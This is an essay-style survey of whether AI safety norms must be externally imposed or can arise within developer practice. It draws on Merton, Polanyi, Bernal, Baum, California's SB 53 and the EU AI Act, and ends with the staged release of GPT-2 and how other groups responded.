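# Whether AI safety norms must be externally imposed or can arise from developer practice

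## Safety norms and the senses in which they are internal or external

AI safety norms are shared rules about preventing harm from artificial intelligence, such as the rule that a company should test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. People who study or govern AI disagree about where these rules can come from. Internalists think adequate safety norms can arise and persist within the community that does the research. Externalists think people outside that community have to set or enforce them. A similar disagreement appeared in twentieth-century debates about science, in which the sociologist Robert Merton and the chemist Michael Polanyi wrote about how scientists govern themselves.

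Both camps can cite Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how it would manage extreme risks from its models, though no law required it to. California then passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which from 1 January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying. Anthropic says much of the new framework grew out of practices it had followed for years. The older policy remains as a voluntary policy and may go further than the law or differ from it.

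An internalist can point out that the practice came before the statute. This is Anthropic's own account, and a company benefits from being seen as the model for a law, but the dates support it. An externalist can point to Anthropic's reason for welcoming the statute, which is that safety commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models grow more capable or competition intensifies. The two readings are compatible, since the first is about who wrote the rule and the second is about what keeps it in force.

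### What counts as a safety norm

A safety norm is a rule about preventing harm from AI that people in a group expect one another to follow and criticise one another for breaking. Harm is meant broadly here. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include all research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems, including bias and loss of privacy as well as catastrophes. But most of the rules that internalists and externalists argue about concern catastrophes.

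The part about expectations follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). She holds that people prefer to follow a social norm if they believe that others follow it and that others think everyone ought to. Someone who loses either belief may stop following the norm, even if their values haven't changed. These beliefs can also be wrong. The entry mentions interviews in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. If AI companies misjudge their rivals in the same way, a norm could fail even though all of them would have followed it.

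The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished norms from habits by the role of criticism, and Shapiro sets out his reasons in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* When someone breaks a social rule, others in the group criticise them, and the group regards that criticism as legitimate. Members also treat the behaviour as a common standard, whereas people can share a habit without noticing it or caring whether it lasts. For example, nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but not because they expect others to.

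The custom of releasing the code used to train AI models is hard to classify as internal or external. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code and only 4 with open-source code, whereas in 2020 the two groups were about equal. The report also treats this change as a loss for safety, because outsiders find it harder to reproduce results or check developers' safety claims. But the counts don't show why researchers used to release code. They may have done so because their colleagues would otherwise have thought badly of them, in which case a norm has weakened, or they may have had little to lose by releasing it, in which case there was no norm.

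Technical standards, company policies, voluntary commitments and laws resemble norms and are often called norms. A technical standard specifies how to build or measure something. For example, California's law counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains, but training a model above or below that threshold is not in itself wrong. A company policy binds the company's staff because managers adopted it, whether or not rival firms know about it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a developer to make or keep. By making one, a developer invites outsiders to hold it to its word but places no duty on anyone else. A law applies even to people who reject it. Any of these can become a norm once developers begin to expect it of each other.

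If a norm exists only where members of the group criticise breaches, then a statute that developers obey purely from fear of a fine is not yet a norm among developers. So externalists can't sensibly hold that outsiders create norms alone. They must mean either that outsiders should write the rules that developers then adopt, or that pressure among developers is too weak unless outsiders add to it. The phrase "externally imposed" doesn't distinguish between these two claims.

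### Origin, motive and enforcement

A norm can be internal or external in three respects: who wrote it, why people follow it, and who checks and punishes.

Origin is the most visible of these senses. Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, uses "norm" loosely, to include regulations. He distinguishes rules that governments set, rules that informal institutions such as journals and universities propose, and rules that emerge unplanned as people try to coordinate with those around them. An internal origin does not guarantee a good rule. Baronchelli warns that spontaneous agreement does not reliably pick the best rule available, and that institutions tend to copy whichever of them moved first or has the most prestige.

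Shapiro argues that by the "internal point of view" Hart meant the view of someone who has internalised a rule, using it to guide their own conduct and to judge other people's, and not simply the view of an insider, as many readers thought. The "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes is an insider who does not take this view, because he obeys the law solely to avoid sanctions. Hart allowed that people may accept a rule out of long-term self-interest, tradition or a wish to do as others do. A company that tests its models because an accident would ruin it can still count as accepting a rule that requires testing, provided it also treats criticism for skipping a test as fair.

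Colleagues, a company's own board or a public official may enforce a safety norm. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and, according to the law firm Steptoe, may seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The table sorts five examples. Its example of a government-backed pledge is the European Union's voluntary code against misinformation, which applies to online platforms and not to AI developers as such, but illustrates this type well.

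| Example | Origin | Motive | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' custom of releasing training code | Internal: researchers | Probably acceptance, convenience or the good opinion of colleagues | Internal: colleagues, if anyone |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as adopted in 2023 | Internal: the company | Acceptance for some staff, keeping one's job for others | Internal: the company |
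| EU voluntary code against misinformation | Mixed: platforms promise, officials prompt | Acceptance, or a wish to avoid stricter rules | Weak: public criticism, and a platform may leave |
| SB 53's duty to follow one's own framework | Mixed: legislators require a framework, the company writes it | Acceptance, fear of penalties, or both | External: the Attorney General |
| EU AI Act's stricter duties for the largest general-purpose models | External: legislators and officials | Acceptance, fear of penalties, or both | External: public authorities |

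Twitter announced in May 2023 that it would leave the EU code. Baronchelli concludes that companies may adhere to a voluntary arrangement only until they choose not to. Developers can't withdraw from the EU AI Act, however. Its stricter duties begin once a model's training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

The motive column is unavoidably the vaguest, because nobody can determine a motive from a document. Public statements help only a little. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to go further, after lobbying against it the year before. One expert thought the company might want to prevent a catastrophe and might also want to hinder its competitors, and both could easily be true.

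A company that writes its own safety rules keeps an advantage even when a public authority later enforces them, because the company decides how much room the wording leaves for interpretation. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

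### Baum's extrinsic and intrinsic measures

In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Seth Baum (2017) distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic measures for getting AI developers to choose designs that are safe and good for society. The terms sound like "external" and "internal" but draw a different distinction. Extrinsic measures induce developers to choose such designs even if they do not want to. Some are constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, and others are incentives, which encourage or discourage them. Baum says these measures generally need some way of ensuring compliance and punishing breaches, because they generally presume unwilling developers. Intrinsic measures make developers want to choose beneficial designs. His examples include cultivating social norms in AI communities, sending messages through people whom developers respect,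 framing safe design attractively and stigmatising harmful design. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises his proposals and adds that researchers who have publicly said they care about safety may come to believe it if others remind them of what they said when they slip.

Baum mainly argues that developers' reactions can decide whether an extrinsic measure works. Laws that make dog owners clean up after their dogs generally succeed even though officials rarely enforce them. A ban can also backfire. Some people believe that a constitutional amendment against flag burning would lead to more flag burning, because it would become a protest against censorship. The literature review adds that the corresponding danger in AI is that researchers may look for ways around a regulation.

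These examples show that reactions can matter, but they provide little evidence of how often they do or how people would react in a company racing its rivals. The flag case is a popular guess about the effect of an amendment, and Baum borrowed from fields such as environmental protection because he found little research on AI itself. His conclusion is also milder than the review suggests. According to the review, he argues that intrinsic measures are more likely to be effective, but his abstract describes them as "at least as important" as extrinsic ones.

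The premise that developers are unwilling to build safely is also questionable. Suppose a developer wants to build safely but will bear the cost only if its competitors do. A law could reassure that developer that its competitors would do the same, without changing what it wants. The threat of punishment would be aimed mainly at others. On Bicchieri's account of norms, we should expect some people to have such conditional preferences.

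Intrinsic measures work by changing what developers want, while extrinsic measures work regardless of what they want. Baum's summary describes extrinsic measures as imposed "from the outside", but insiders can write them. He counts institutional policies as extrinsic, which would include a laboratory's own rule that staff be disciplined for skipping a safety test. Outsiders can also use intrinsic measures. For example, a government could ask an admired researcher to speak to her colleagues about safety.

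The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci define internal motivation more narrowly, and *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (2024) follows them. They call motivation intrinsic when someone does a thing because it is inherently enjoyable, and extrinsic when someone does it for a separate outcome. A judge who applies the law to collect a salary is extrinsically motivated in their sense, yet she accepts the law in Hart's sense. Few people enjoy filling in a safety assessment, so Hart's test of whether the developer treats the rule as its own standard is more useful for safety norms.

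### Whose community, and whose right

"The community that does the research" once suggested university scientists, but Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%) to industry and only one to academia. The rest came from collaborations between the two and from other bodies. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The figures come from a list curated by the research group Epoch AI, which selects models for technical advances, historical significance or citations. The list does not cover every model, and it includes some that are not frontier models, but no plausible correction would put universities back in the lead. Norms "internal" to frontier research are therefore now mostly norms within and between companies that sell the product. This limits the reach of Baum's advice to study the social psychology of AI researchers, because researchers share the decision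 to release a model with managers and investors.

Three claims get confused in arguments about AI safety norms. The first is historical and concerns where the norms have come from. Anthropic's 2023 policy is good evidence that a developer can write one unprompted. The second is causal and concerns what makes norms hold. A rule's origin is a poor guide to whether a company will keep it, since companies may drop rules they wrote and come to accept rules they fought. The third is about legitimacy, or who has the right to set norms when most of the people at risk don't work for AI companies. Someone might grant that developers write the best rules and follow them faithfully, but still deny that developers have the right to set them.

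*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the question of legitimacy early. It asked which processes should govern a normative culture for AI, so that the culture produces strong, enforceable norms without protecting rigid or biased ones, and how more people could come to see themselves as insiders. Baronchelli also raises this question, noting that when Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, said AI is too important not to regulate well, he did not say who should judge what "well" means.

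Each view has a strong and a moderate form. A strong internalist holds that developers can write adequate safety norms, follow them out of conviction and enforce them among themselves, so outside rules add little and may provoke evasion. A moderate internalist welcomes outside enforcement but thinks it works only where developers already accept the substance of the rule. Baum is closer to the moderate position, since he allows for combining internal and external measures.

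The strong externalist replies that, whatever developers write or believe, they will abandon their norms once following them becomes expensive, so outsiders must both set the rules and enforce them. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) argues that keeping to ethical principles takes time and money, while breaking them can be profitable, for instance by winning a lucrative defence contract. It cites a survey that found 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, 88% of them released since 2016, so the problem was not a lack of written principles. A moderate externalist lets developers draft much of the content and grants that many of them mean it, but insists that outsiders must be able to check compliance and punish violations.

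Moderate internalists and moderate externalists can support the same institutions. For example, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) proposes praise, criticism and economic rewards as complements to monitoring and direct regulation, which both could accept. They disagree about what happens when following a norm puts a developer at a disadvantage to its rivals and outside enforcement is weak. The moderate internalist expects developers to keep following a rule they have accepted, much as dog owners clean up after their dogs when no officer is watching. The moderate externalist expects developers to stop following the rule while leaving its wording in place.

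## Internalist and externalist accounts of the norms of science

Scientists compete to be first with a discovery, which gives them a reason to cut corners. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, tried to explain why so few of them seemed to cheat in this way. He argued that they work under rules that their own community teaches and enforces. The rules serve the goal of science, which he described as "the extension of certified knowledge", meaning knowledge that is logically consistent and supported by evidence. He also argued that scientists believe the rules are right as well as technically useful.

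### Merton's four norms

Universalism requires scientists to judge claims by impersonal criteria, whoever makes them, and to open scientific careers to anyone with the ability. Merton's "communism", which later writers often call "communalism", makes findings the property of the scientific community, so a discoverer may claim recognition but not ownership, and has a duty to publish. Disinterestedness forbids scientists to advance themselves through unfounded claims, whatever their private motives. Organised scepticism requires them to suspend judgement and test beliefs against evidence and logic, including beliefs that a church, business or government would prefer to protect.

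Merton found evidence for these norms in how people react to breaches, which is much the same test that Hart used to tell a rule from a habit. The novelist Aldous Huxley admired the genius of the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish but thought him "selfish and anti-social" for keeping important discoveries to himself. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars signed a wartime manifesto, and German, French and English scientists began accusing one another of dishonest and incompetent work. Merton thought that even this episode was evidence of universalism, because national bias is a disgrace only to people who accept that nationality should not matter.

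Merton thought fraud was rare in science because other experts can check published results, not because scientists are unusually honest people. A scientist who cheats can expect colleagues to find out, so honest work is in the scientist's own interest, and anyone who has internalised the norm will also feel guilty about breaking it. Merton offered no count of frauds, and a count would miss the undetected ones. He also expected this control to weaken wherever scientists deal mainly with laypeople, as doctors and lawyers do, because laypeople often cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one.

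Outsiders have sometimes had to defend these norms against scientists. When members of the Royal Society of London wanted to keep out John Graunt, a tradesman who pioneered the study of population statistics, Charles II rebuked them and told them to admit any other tradesmen like him they found. Merton added that governments may have to step in to keep opportunities open to talent. So a norm can originate among scientists and still depend on outsiders to enforce it.

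### Polanyi's republic of science

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, went further and argued that scientists make the most progress when nobody directs them. He concluded that scientists who choose their own problems already coordinate their work, because each adjusts to the published results of the rest, a process he called mutual adjustment. Isolated scientists would soon run out of worthwhile problems because each depends on what the others have found, whereas people shelling peas at the same table would shell just as many if someone separated them.

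Polanyi compared scientific work to a group of people assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle. If they divide up the pieces and work separately, they will get almost nowhere, because few of any one person's pieces fit together. They do best working in full view of one another, because every piece one person places shows someone else what to try next. Nobody knows in advance how the picture will turn out, so each decision should fall to whoever is best able to make it. A supervisor who gave all the orders would limit the group to what one person could notice. For the same reason, Polanyi thought, central direction would bring scientific progress "virtually to a standstill".

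Scientists who choose freely still need a way to tell good work from bad. According to Polanyi, they judge a contribution by its plausibility, its originality and its value, which depends on its accuracy, its importance for theory and the interest of its subject. The demand for plausibility keeps out cranks, but it can also exclude careful work. In 1947 the distinguished physicist Lord Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms hitting a metal wire could give it up to a hundred electron volts of energy. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no mistake in the experiment, but none of them believed the result or thought the experiment worth repeating. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by ignoring it. He accepted that scientific opinion would sometimes suppress good unorthodox work, because he thought bad work could not be kept out otherwise.

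Polanyi argued that scientists can share a standard, even though each understands only a small part of science, because their competence overlaps. Each scientist can judge work in neighbouring fields as well as her own, and scientists in those fields can judge work in the fields next to theirs. An astronomer who cannot assess a medical paper can therefore rely on a chain of colleagues, each of whom trusts the next. Through this network scientists decide who gets jobs, grants and space in journals. Some have more influence than others, but Polanyi described their authority as "established between scientists, not above them".

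He also denied that anyone could steer research towards useful ends. In *The Republic of Science* he recalled a BBC programme of January 1945 on which neither he nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. The atomic bomb provided one within months. If two well-informed people could not foresee this use forty years after the theory was published, Einstein could hardly have been aiming at it.

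Polanyi believed that the Royal Society had tested central coordination. In 1945 the body that distributed government money to British universities asked the Society to help balance research between subjects. The Society's committees listed neglected subjects, and after a year it sent the universities seven recommendations for new schools of research. One was for a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester ever mentioned it to Polanyi, who was professor of physical chemistry there. He concluded that a central authority cannot improve on the choices scientists make for themselves.

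The episode proves less than Polanyi claimed. The Royal Society could only give advice, so the episode shows that universities ignored a weak committee, but it is little evidence of what they would have done with a powerful one. Fehér makes a related point in *Science and Liberalism* about the jigsaw puzzle, which could at most show that outside direction is unnecessary. To argue that it is harmful, Polanyi compared science to a living organism, which grows by itself and can be killed by interference. His example of the bomb is awkward too, because a government programme built it by directing thousands of people towards one goal. He could reply that their work was technology and that it rested on discoveries nobody had planned.

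### Bernal's case for directing science

Polanyi was arguing against a group of left-wing British scientists, above all the crystallographer J.D. Bernal. According to Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* (2020), Bernal proposed in 1937, on behalf of the Parliamentary Science Committee, that Britain reorganise and fund its science to prepare for war. Bernal (1938) made the general case in an essay, *The Social Function of Science*, and followed it in January 1939 with a book of the same name. He argued that humanity now has the means to end starvation, disease, slavery and war, but that these evils persist because people are tied to outdated political and economic systems. He thought science could not be called properly applied until they were gone. The Spectator (1939) singled out this passage as a possible theme for the whole book.

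Bernal held that scientists do not stay neutral by ignoring the social significance of their work. They leave others to use it for their own ends, and may lose the freedom to inquire as a result. He also thought that the full development of science for human benefit was incompatible with capitalism. *Red information scientist* recounts that Bernal's book included a blueprint for reforming how British scientists communicate. He therefore wanted to organise even the exchange of results on which Polanyi's mutual adjustment depends.

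The two men agreed on some points despite their quarrel. Bernal wrote that scientists collaborate willingly: "Not orders, but advice, determine action." He also expected research to produce a series of unpredictable changes in technology. They disagreed about whether society should choose the purposes of research. Bernal thought it should, but his essay does not explain how a society would decide what it needs, or what would happen if officials got it wrong.

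Polanyi thought the Soviet Union had shown what happens when the state directs science. Fehér reports that he came away from a 1935 visit with a very bad impression and was horrified by the Lysenko affair, in which the state backed an agronomist who rejected genetics. The affair is strong evidence against letting officials decide which theories are true, but weaker evidence against letting them decide what research is for, since a government can fund work on malaria without ruling on what causes it.

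### What historians mean by internalism and externalism

Historians of science use "internalism" and "externalism" for a different dispute, about what explains the course of science. Internalists explain it by ideas, evidence and arguments, while externalists look to economic, religious or political conditions. The Soviet physicist Boris Hessen gave a famous externalist account in 1931, tracing Newton's physics to the technical needs of trade, industry and war. Bernal saw Hessen's account as the starting point in England for a new view of the history of science.

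Merton also contributed to this dispute with a 1938 study that linked the rise of science in seventeenth-century England to Puritanism. *The three Merton theses* sets out the historian Steven Shapin's reading of Merton, on which Puritanism was one factor among several, not necessarily the strongest, and Merton never claimed that social factors determined the content of scientific knowledge.

Neither kind of history settles who should set the norms of science. Merton thought that Puritan values had helped science grow, and also that scientists should judge one another's claims. Polanyi found it harder to separate the two questions. Fehér accuses him of assuming that an idea with social origins could not be true, which would explain why he resisted even modest claims about society's influence on science. The same confusion can arise over AI. Competition between companies may well explain which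 abilities developers give their models, but we cannot infer from this whether the companies or somebody else should write the safety rules.

### Whether scientists follow the norms

Ian Mitroff tested Merton's account by interviewing 42 of the most prestigious scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, over about three and a half years. In 1974 he reported that each of Merton's norms had an opposing "counter-norm". Scientists kept their newest findings secret to make sure of being first. They judged work partly by the reputation of who had done it, competed for funding and recognition, and spent their careers promoting their own theories. Many of them thought the idea of an emotionally detached scientist was naive. Mitroff argued that science needs both sets of norms. A researcher who gave up a theory at the first contrary result, for example, would abandon some good ones.

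Mitroff studied 42 eminent scientists on an unusually competitive project, so his findings may not hold for scientists in general. A defender of Merton can also say that people often break norms without abolishing them, and that whether a norm survives depends on how colleagues respond to violations. The norm of sharing survived if lunar scientists kept secrets but resented secrecy in others, but if they approved of secrecy as sensible conduct, they had a different norm. Mitroff's term "counter-norm" implies approval, which makes his challenge more serious than a list of lapses would be.

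In *Real Science* (2000), the physicist John Ziman asked what happens to the norms when scientists work for a company. Industrial research is proprietary, because the employer may keep the results. It deals with local technical problems more than general understanding, and researchers work under managers who commission them to reach practical goals. Employers value them more as expert problem-solvers than for their creativity. Ziman thought that universities were coming to resemble industry in these ways.

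Merton had already noted that scientific communism is incompatible with treating technology as private property, and he quoted an 1897 American court ruling that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public. Some scientists responded to this conflict by patenting their own work so that the public could use it. Ziman's point is a stronger objection than Mitroff's to the hope of finding Merton's norms in an AI company, because the Apollo scientists kept secrets until they could publish, whereas a company may never publish.

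*Merton Redux* (2026), by the sociologists Natalie Aviles and Janet Vertesi in Issues in Science and Technology, defends Merton while granting that his norms describe scientists poorly, as critics have said since the 1970s. Merton was writing while the Nazis were taking over German science, and Aviles and Vertesi think he was recommending institutions that could protect research from such a state. They see his norms at work in the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research and have scientists assess one another's grant applications, and in NASA, where a survey of the research community helps to set priorities. They wrote in response to the second Trump administration, under which staff at the Institutes have protested the cancellation of grants that had passed peer review.

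Issues in Science and Technology published two replies together as *Autonomy Is the Pulsing Heart of Science* (2026). One agrees that autonomy was central for Merton but says that scientists now often violate his ethos. The other calls the defence nostalgic. Its author argues that after the Second World War American scientists came to feel entitled to public money with little oversight, and that their condescension helped turn the public against them. He would return to the earlier system of peer review if he could, but complains that it let high-status scientists make poorly supported claims about priorities and methods with little challenge.

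Reading Merton as a reformer answers Mitroff's objection but weakens the internalist's case. If the norms prescribe how scientists ought to behave, they are no longer evidence that a research community will police itself. In the American case, the norms survived inside agencies that Congress had funded and made independent of politicians. When politicians stopped respecting that independence, scientists' commitment to the norms could not protect the grants.

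### Limits on inquiry that outsiders may set

The philosopher Heather Douglas gives up the idea that scientific autonomy must be complete. She thinks inquiry needs four norms of its own. Researchers must respond to criticism, welcome people with diverse perspectives, keep debate open to new evidence, and observe limits on what they study and how. The limits can come from outside science, as when the law forbids the development of biological weapons or requires informed consent in medical research on human subjects. Scientists can also impose limits on themselves, as they have with editing the human germline.

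Douglas accepts a limit only if it is public, clear, well reasoned and narrow. She thinks the Dickey Amendment of 1996 fails this test. It barred America's Centers for Disease Control from funding research that promoted gun control, but was so vague that researchers avoided studying the effects of guns on public health at all. On her account, politicians can forbid a dangerous experiment for good reasons without damaging science, but they damage it when they bring political habits into it, such as demanding loyalty or closing a debate early.

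Douglas's account improves on Polanyi's because it can address whether scientists may do anything their methods call for. Fehér points out that Polanyi never discussed this question, even though Josef Mengele's experiments on prisoners had made it urgent. Douglas can say that scientists should decide whether an experiment supports its conclusion, while the public has a say in whether they may perform it. In AI, the same division would leave researchers to judge how well a test measures a dangerous ability and let legislators require the test.

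### Research culture as a form of governance

Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, thinks that arguments about controlling dangerous research often present a false choice between strict control from above and no control at all. Her example of control from above comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. He warns that someone will sooner or later draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The remedies he considers include heavy surveillance and a form of global government, though he concedes that these may not be desirable overall. Sundaram also rejects leaving matters to the market, since no insurer could pay out after human extinction.

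Sundaram proposes to define governance as the way technologies are "shaped and steered", which covers much more than regulation. Universities govern research in this sense when they train students, and so do funders and professional bodies when they decide what to support. A laboratory's habits also matter, and education can change them because new researchers enter a field each year. But a doctoral student usually depends on a supervisor for money, equipment and direction, so she wants universities to protect students who raise ethical concerns.

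Sundaram's best evidence comes from people who do biology outside universities and companies, often in community laboratories. Others have feared that these people might engineer a dangerous pathogen unsupervised. Sundaram interviewed some of them and found a good deal of self-government. Many laboratories make members follow a code of ethics, and they may interview applicants or require people to work in pairs. In 2020, leaders of several laboratories helped to publish a biosafety handbook. She finds similar efforts among AI researchers. For example, NeurIPS, a leading conference, began requiring authors in 2020 to discuss the wider effects of their work. Her best-known historical case is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA.

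The community laboratories show that people can build a culture of safety without being ordered to, but they do not show how much of the safety comes from that culture. National biosafety law covers all of them, and their members want to be seen to behave well because outsiders already distrust them. A company racing to release a product has different incentives. Sundaram reports that in pathogen research, outsiders such as epidemiologists and biosecurity specialists have usually been the ones to raise safety concerns. She also notes that business and the military dominate research funding. Her argument is a good one against the view that only law can govern science, but a moderate externalist can accept nearly all of it and still ask who will check that a laboratory follows its code.

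### Whether the defence of autonomy covers AI safety

Polanyi did not intend to defend industry, and said in *The Republic of Science* that he had "merely set aside" the vast amount of research in industrial and government laboratories. Fehér shows that this fits Polanyi's wider view of applied science, in which the task comes from outside and success means being useful, so social direction does no harm and may even help. Since companies now build nearly all notable AI models, most frontier development falls outside the research Polanyi was defending.

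Training an AI model is arguably a kind of exploration, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. Fehér gives this view some support by calling Polanyi's line between pure and applied science vague. But treating training as exploration weakens the case for autonomy. Polanyi argued that nobody can foresee the benefits of a discovery. If so, researchers cannot foresee its dangers either, and the atomic bomb was a danger as well as an application. Regulators may be no better at prediction, but they can require a test before release without knowing the result in advance.

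Polanyi's argument was also about how to make science advance as fast as possible. He accepted that a society might abhor scientific progress and stop whole branches of it, and denied only that it could steer them. A society that wants safer AI may accept slower progress, and its rules need not tell researchers which problems to work on. In this respect, a duty to test models before release is more like informed consent in medicine than a Soviet five-year plan.

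A further difficulty is that Merton's norms work against falsehood partly because scientists are harmed by one another's errors. A physicist who relies on a false result wastes her own time, so she has a reason to check it and to complain if it is wrong. A developer that copies a rival's unsafe method may lose nothing, because the people harmed could be strangers to both companies. We therefore cannot assume that the same mechanism will protect people outside the field.

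One of Merton's norms could make AI more dangerous. He wrote that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when the person suppressing it has no ulterior motive. A laboratory that keeps a method secret because it could help someone build a weapon would break this norm. AI researchers who want a norm of withholding dangerous results will have to argue for an exception to the older one.

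The time between a discovery and its use also matters. By Polanyi's count, physicists had to make another dozen or more major discoveries before anyone could use relativity in a bomb. But anyone who downloads a trained AI model can use it the same day without understanding how it works. This difference is relevant to Toby Shevlane's study of AI research outputs. Scientists can take years to settle a disagreement about a theory, usually with little harm, but developers cannot take back a model that thousands of people have already copied.

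Overlapping competence could still be useful for checking safety claims. A biologist can judge whether a test of a model's knowledge of pathogens is realistic, and a machine-learning researcher can judge whether the testers tried hard enough to draw that knowledge out. Together they could assess a claim that neither could assess alone. But they need to see how the developer ran the test, and in the kind of research Ziman described, the developer decides whether to show them.

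## The argument that safety norms can grow out of research practice

The case for letting AI researchers set their own safety norms rests on four premises: the people who build a system know most about its hazards, people follow rules they accept even when no one is checking, research practice can change faster than law, and good engineers will care about safety because it is part of doing the work well. If all four are true, outsiders have little to add to the norms researchers develop themselves.

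Between 2019 and 2021, several groups of AI researchers tried to change how their field publishes and releases its work because they feared others would misuse it. No law required this, so their attempts are a fair test of the argument's premises.

### The premises and their best objections

The claim about knowledge extends Polanyi's view that each decision should fall to whoever is best placed to make it. The developers who train a model are the first to see what it can do, so for a time only they can warn of a new danger. But they may not know what people will do with the model. Shevlane observes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that AI researchers usually know little about how others use their work, and often regard the matter as outside their job. An internalist can reply that researchers are free to consult people who study propaganda or crime, but those people cannot ask about an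 ability they have never heard of. This reply shows that developers must help identify hazards, but not that they are the best judges of how serious those hazards are.

Researchers' acceptance of a norm matters because much of their work is unobserved. An inspector can check whether a company ran a test, but will rarely know whether a researcher ignored an odd result. However, some norms fail when even a few people reject them. If ninety-nine laboratories withhold a dangerous model and one publishes a copy, anyone can get it. Internalists reply that delaying its release has some value, and that colleagues may be able to persuade the last laboratory when no official has power over it.

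A laboratory can change its release policy in a week, while a statute may take years. But the laboratory can reverse the change just as quickly, so speed is a doubtful advantage once the rule becomes burdensome. Internalists can reply that nobody knows which rules are right in a young field, so it is better to try rules that are easy to drop and let legislators copy the ones that work. Anthropic says much of its filing under California's law grew out of its earlier practice, which would fit this pattern.

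The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated the claim about good work with bridge builders, who do not treat keeping a bridge up as an extra, because a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge. However, everyone can see when a bridge has fallen, and bridge builders also answer to building codes and courts. AI researchers mostly judge a model by its scores on standard tasks, and a model with excellent scores may still help somebody write propaganda. Internalists reply that a field can change what it counts as good work. Shevlane notes that reviewers at AI conferences already view papers more favorably when they link to their code. If researchers came to expect code from one another, they could also come to expect evidence of safety.

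### The staged release of GPT-2

Shevlane wanted to know how a concern about risk could enter the AI field's rules on sharing research, and left aside who ought to govern AI. Between 2019 and 2021, he conducted 42 interviews with 37 people. Some were designing new sharing rules, and others were affected by them. The sample was not random, since he found many of them by emailing conference authors, and he thinks those who replied were probably more interested in risk than those who did not. Some seemed to treat him almost as a journalist and defended the existing system.

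Under the existing system, researchers presented papers at conferences and posted their code online, often with the trained model. They could demand a citation but could not stop anyone from using their ideas, much as Merton's norm of communism requires. The system did not account for risk, even though strangers could download and use the models.

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2, which had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued the story and added a biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it published only a small version with 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and withheld larger ones of up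 to 1.5 billion. It planned to publish larger versions over time while watching for misuse of the smaller ones, an approach it later called "staged release".

OpenAI's staff were not sure that GPT-2 was dangerous. One of them told Shevlane that they wanted to start changing publication norms while the idea still looked like a joke, so that the field would be ready when it mattered. The staff had also noticed Google researchers listing realistic long articles among the "exciting potential applications" of a related model, and wanted to frame the subject first. These insiders were trying to establish a norm before any harm had occurred, as internalists would hope.

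Other groups were soon able to build similar models. Shevlane traced what they did.

| Month in 2019 | Group | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Published the training code and smaller versions of Grover, a model for writing fake news; held back the largest until September |
| June | Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany | Announced a copy of GPT-2, then decided not to release it |
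| August | Two graduate students at Brown University | Released a model of 1.5 billion parameters |
| August | NVIDIA, a maker of AI chips | Published code for training a model of 8.3 billion parameters, but not the model |
| September | Salesforce, a software company | Released a model of 1.6 billion parameters |
| November | OpenAI | Released the largest GPT-2 |

The Grover team built its model to study the threat. Readers rated the model's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people, but the team had also built models that could detect it. Its lead author thought OpenAI was wrong to keep GPT-2 from researchers, because they needed it to develop defences. He still withheld his largest model from the public at first, because releasing it might "rub people the wrong way", but he sent it to researchers who asked. He screened them only lightly, by searching for each person's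 name, and a university address helped. On Bicchieri's account, he was following a norm when he withheld the model, because he did what some colleagues expected even though he did not share their fears.

Leahy's case is better evidence for the internalist. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and planned to publish his copy of GPT-2 unless somebody changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy explained to him how propagandists might use such a model, which moved him but did not convince him. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group he admired for its work on the safety of superintelligent AI. The researcher thought that GPT-2 would do little harm, but argued that laboratories needed a norm of taking their time over releases. Leahy agreed at once, because he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break that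 norm. His model later turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2, so his restraint probably made little practical difference.

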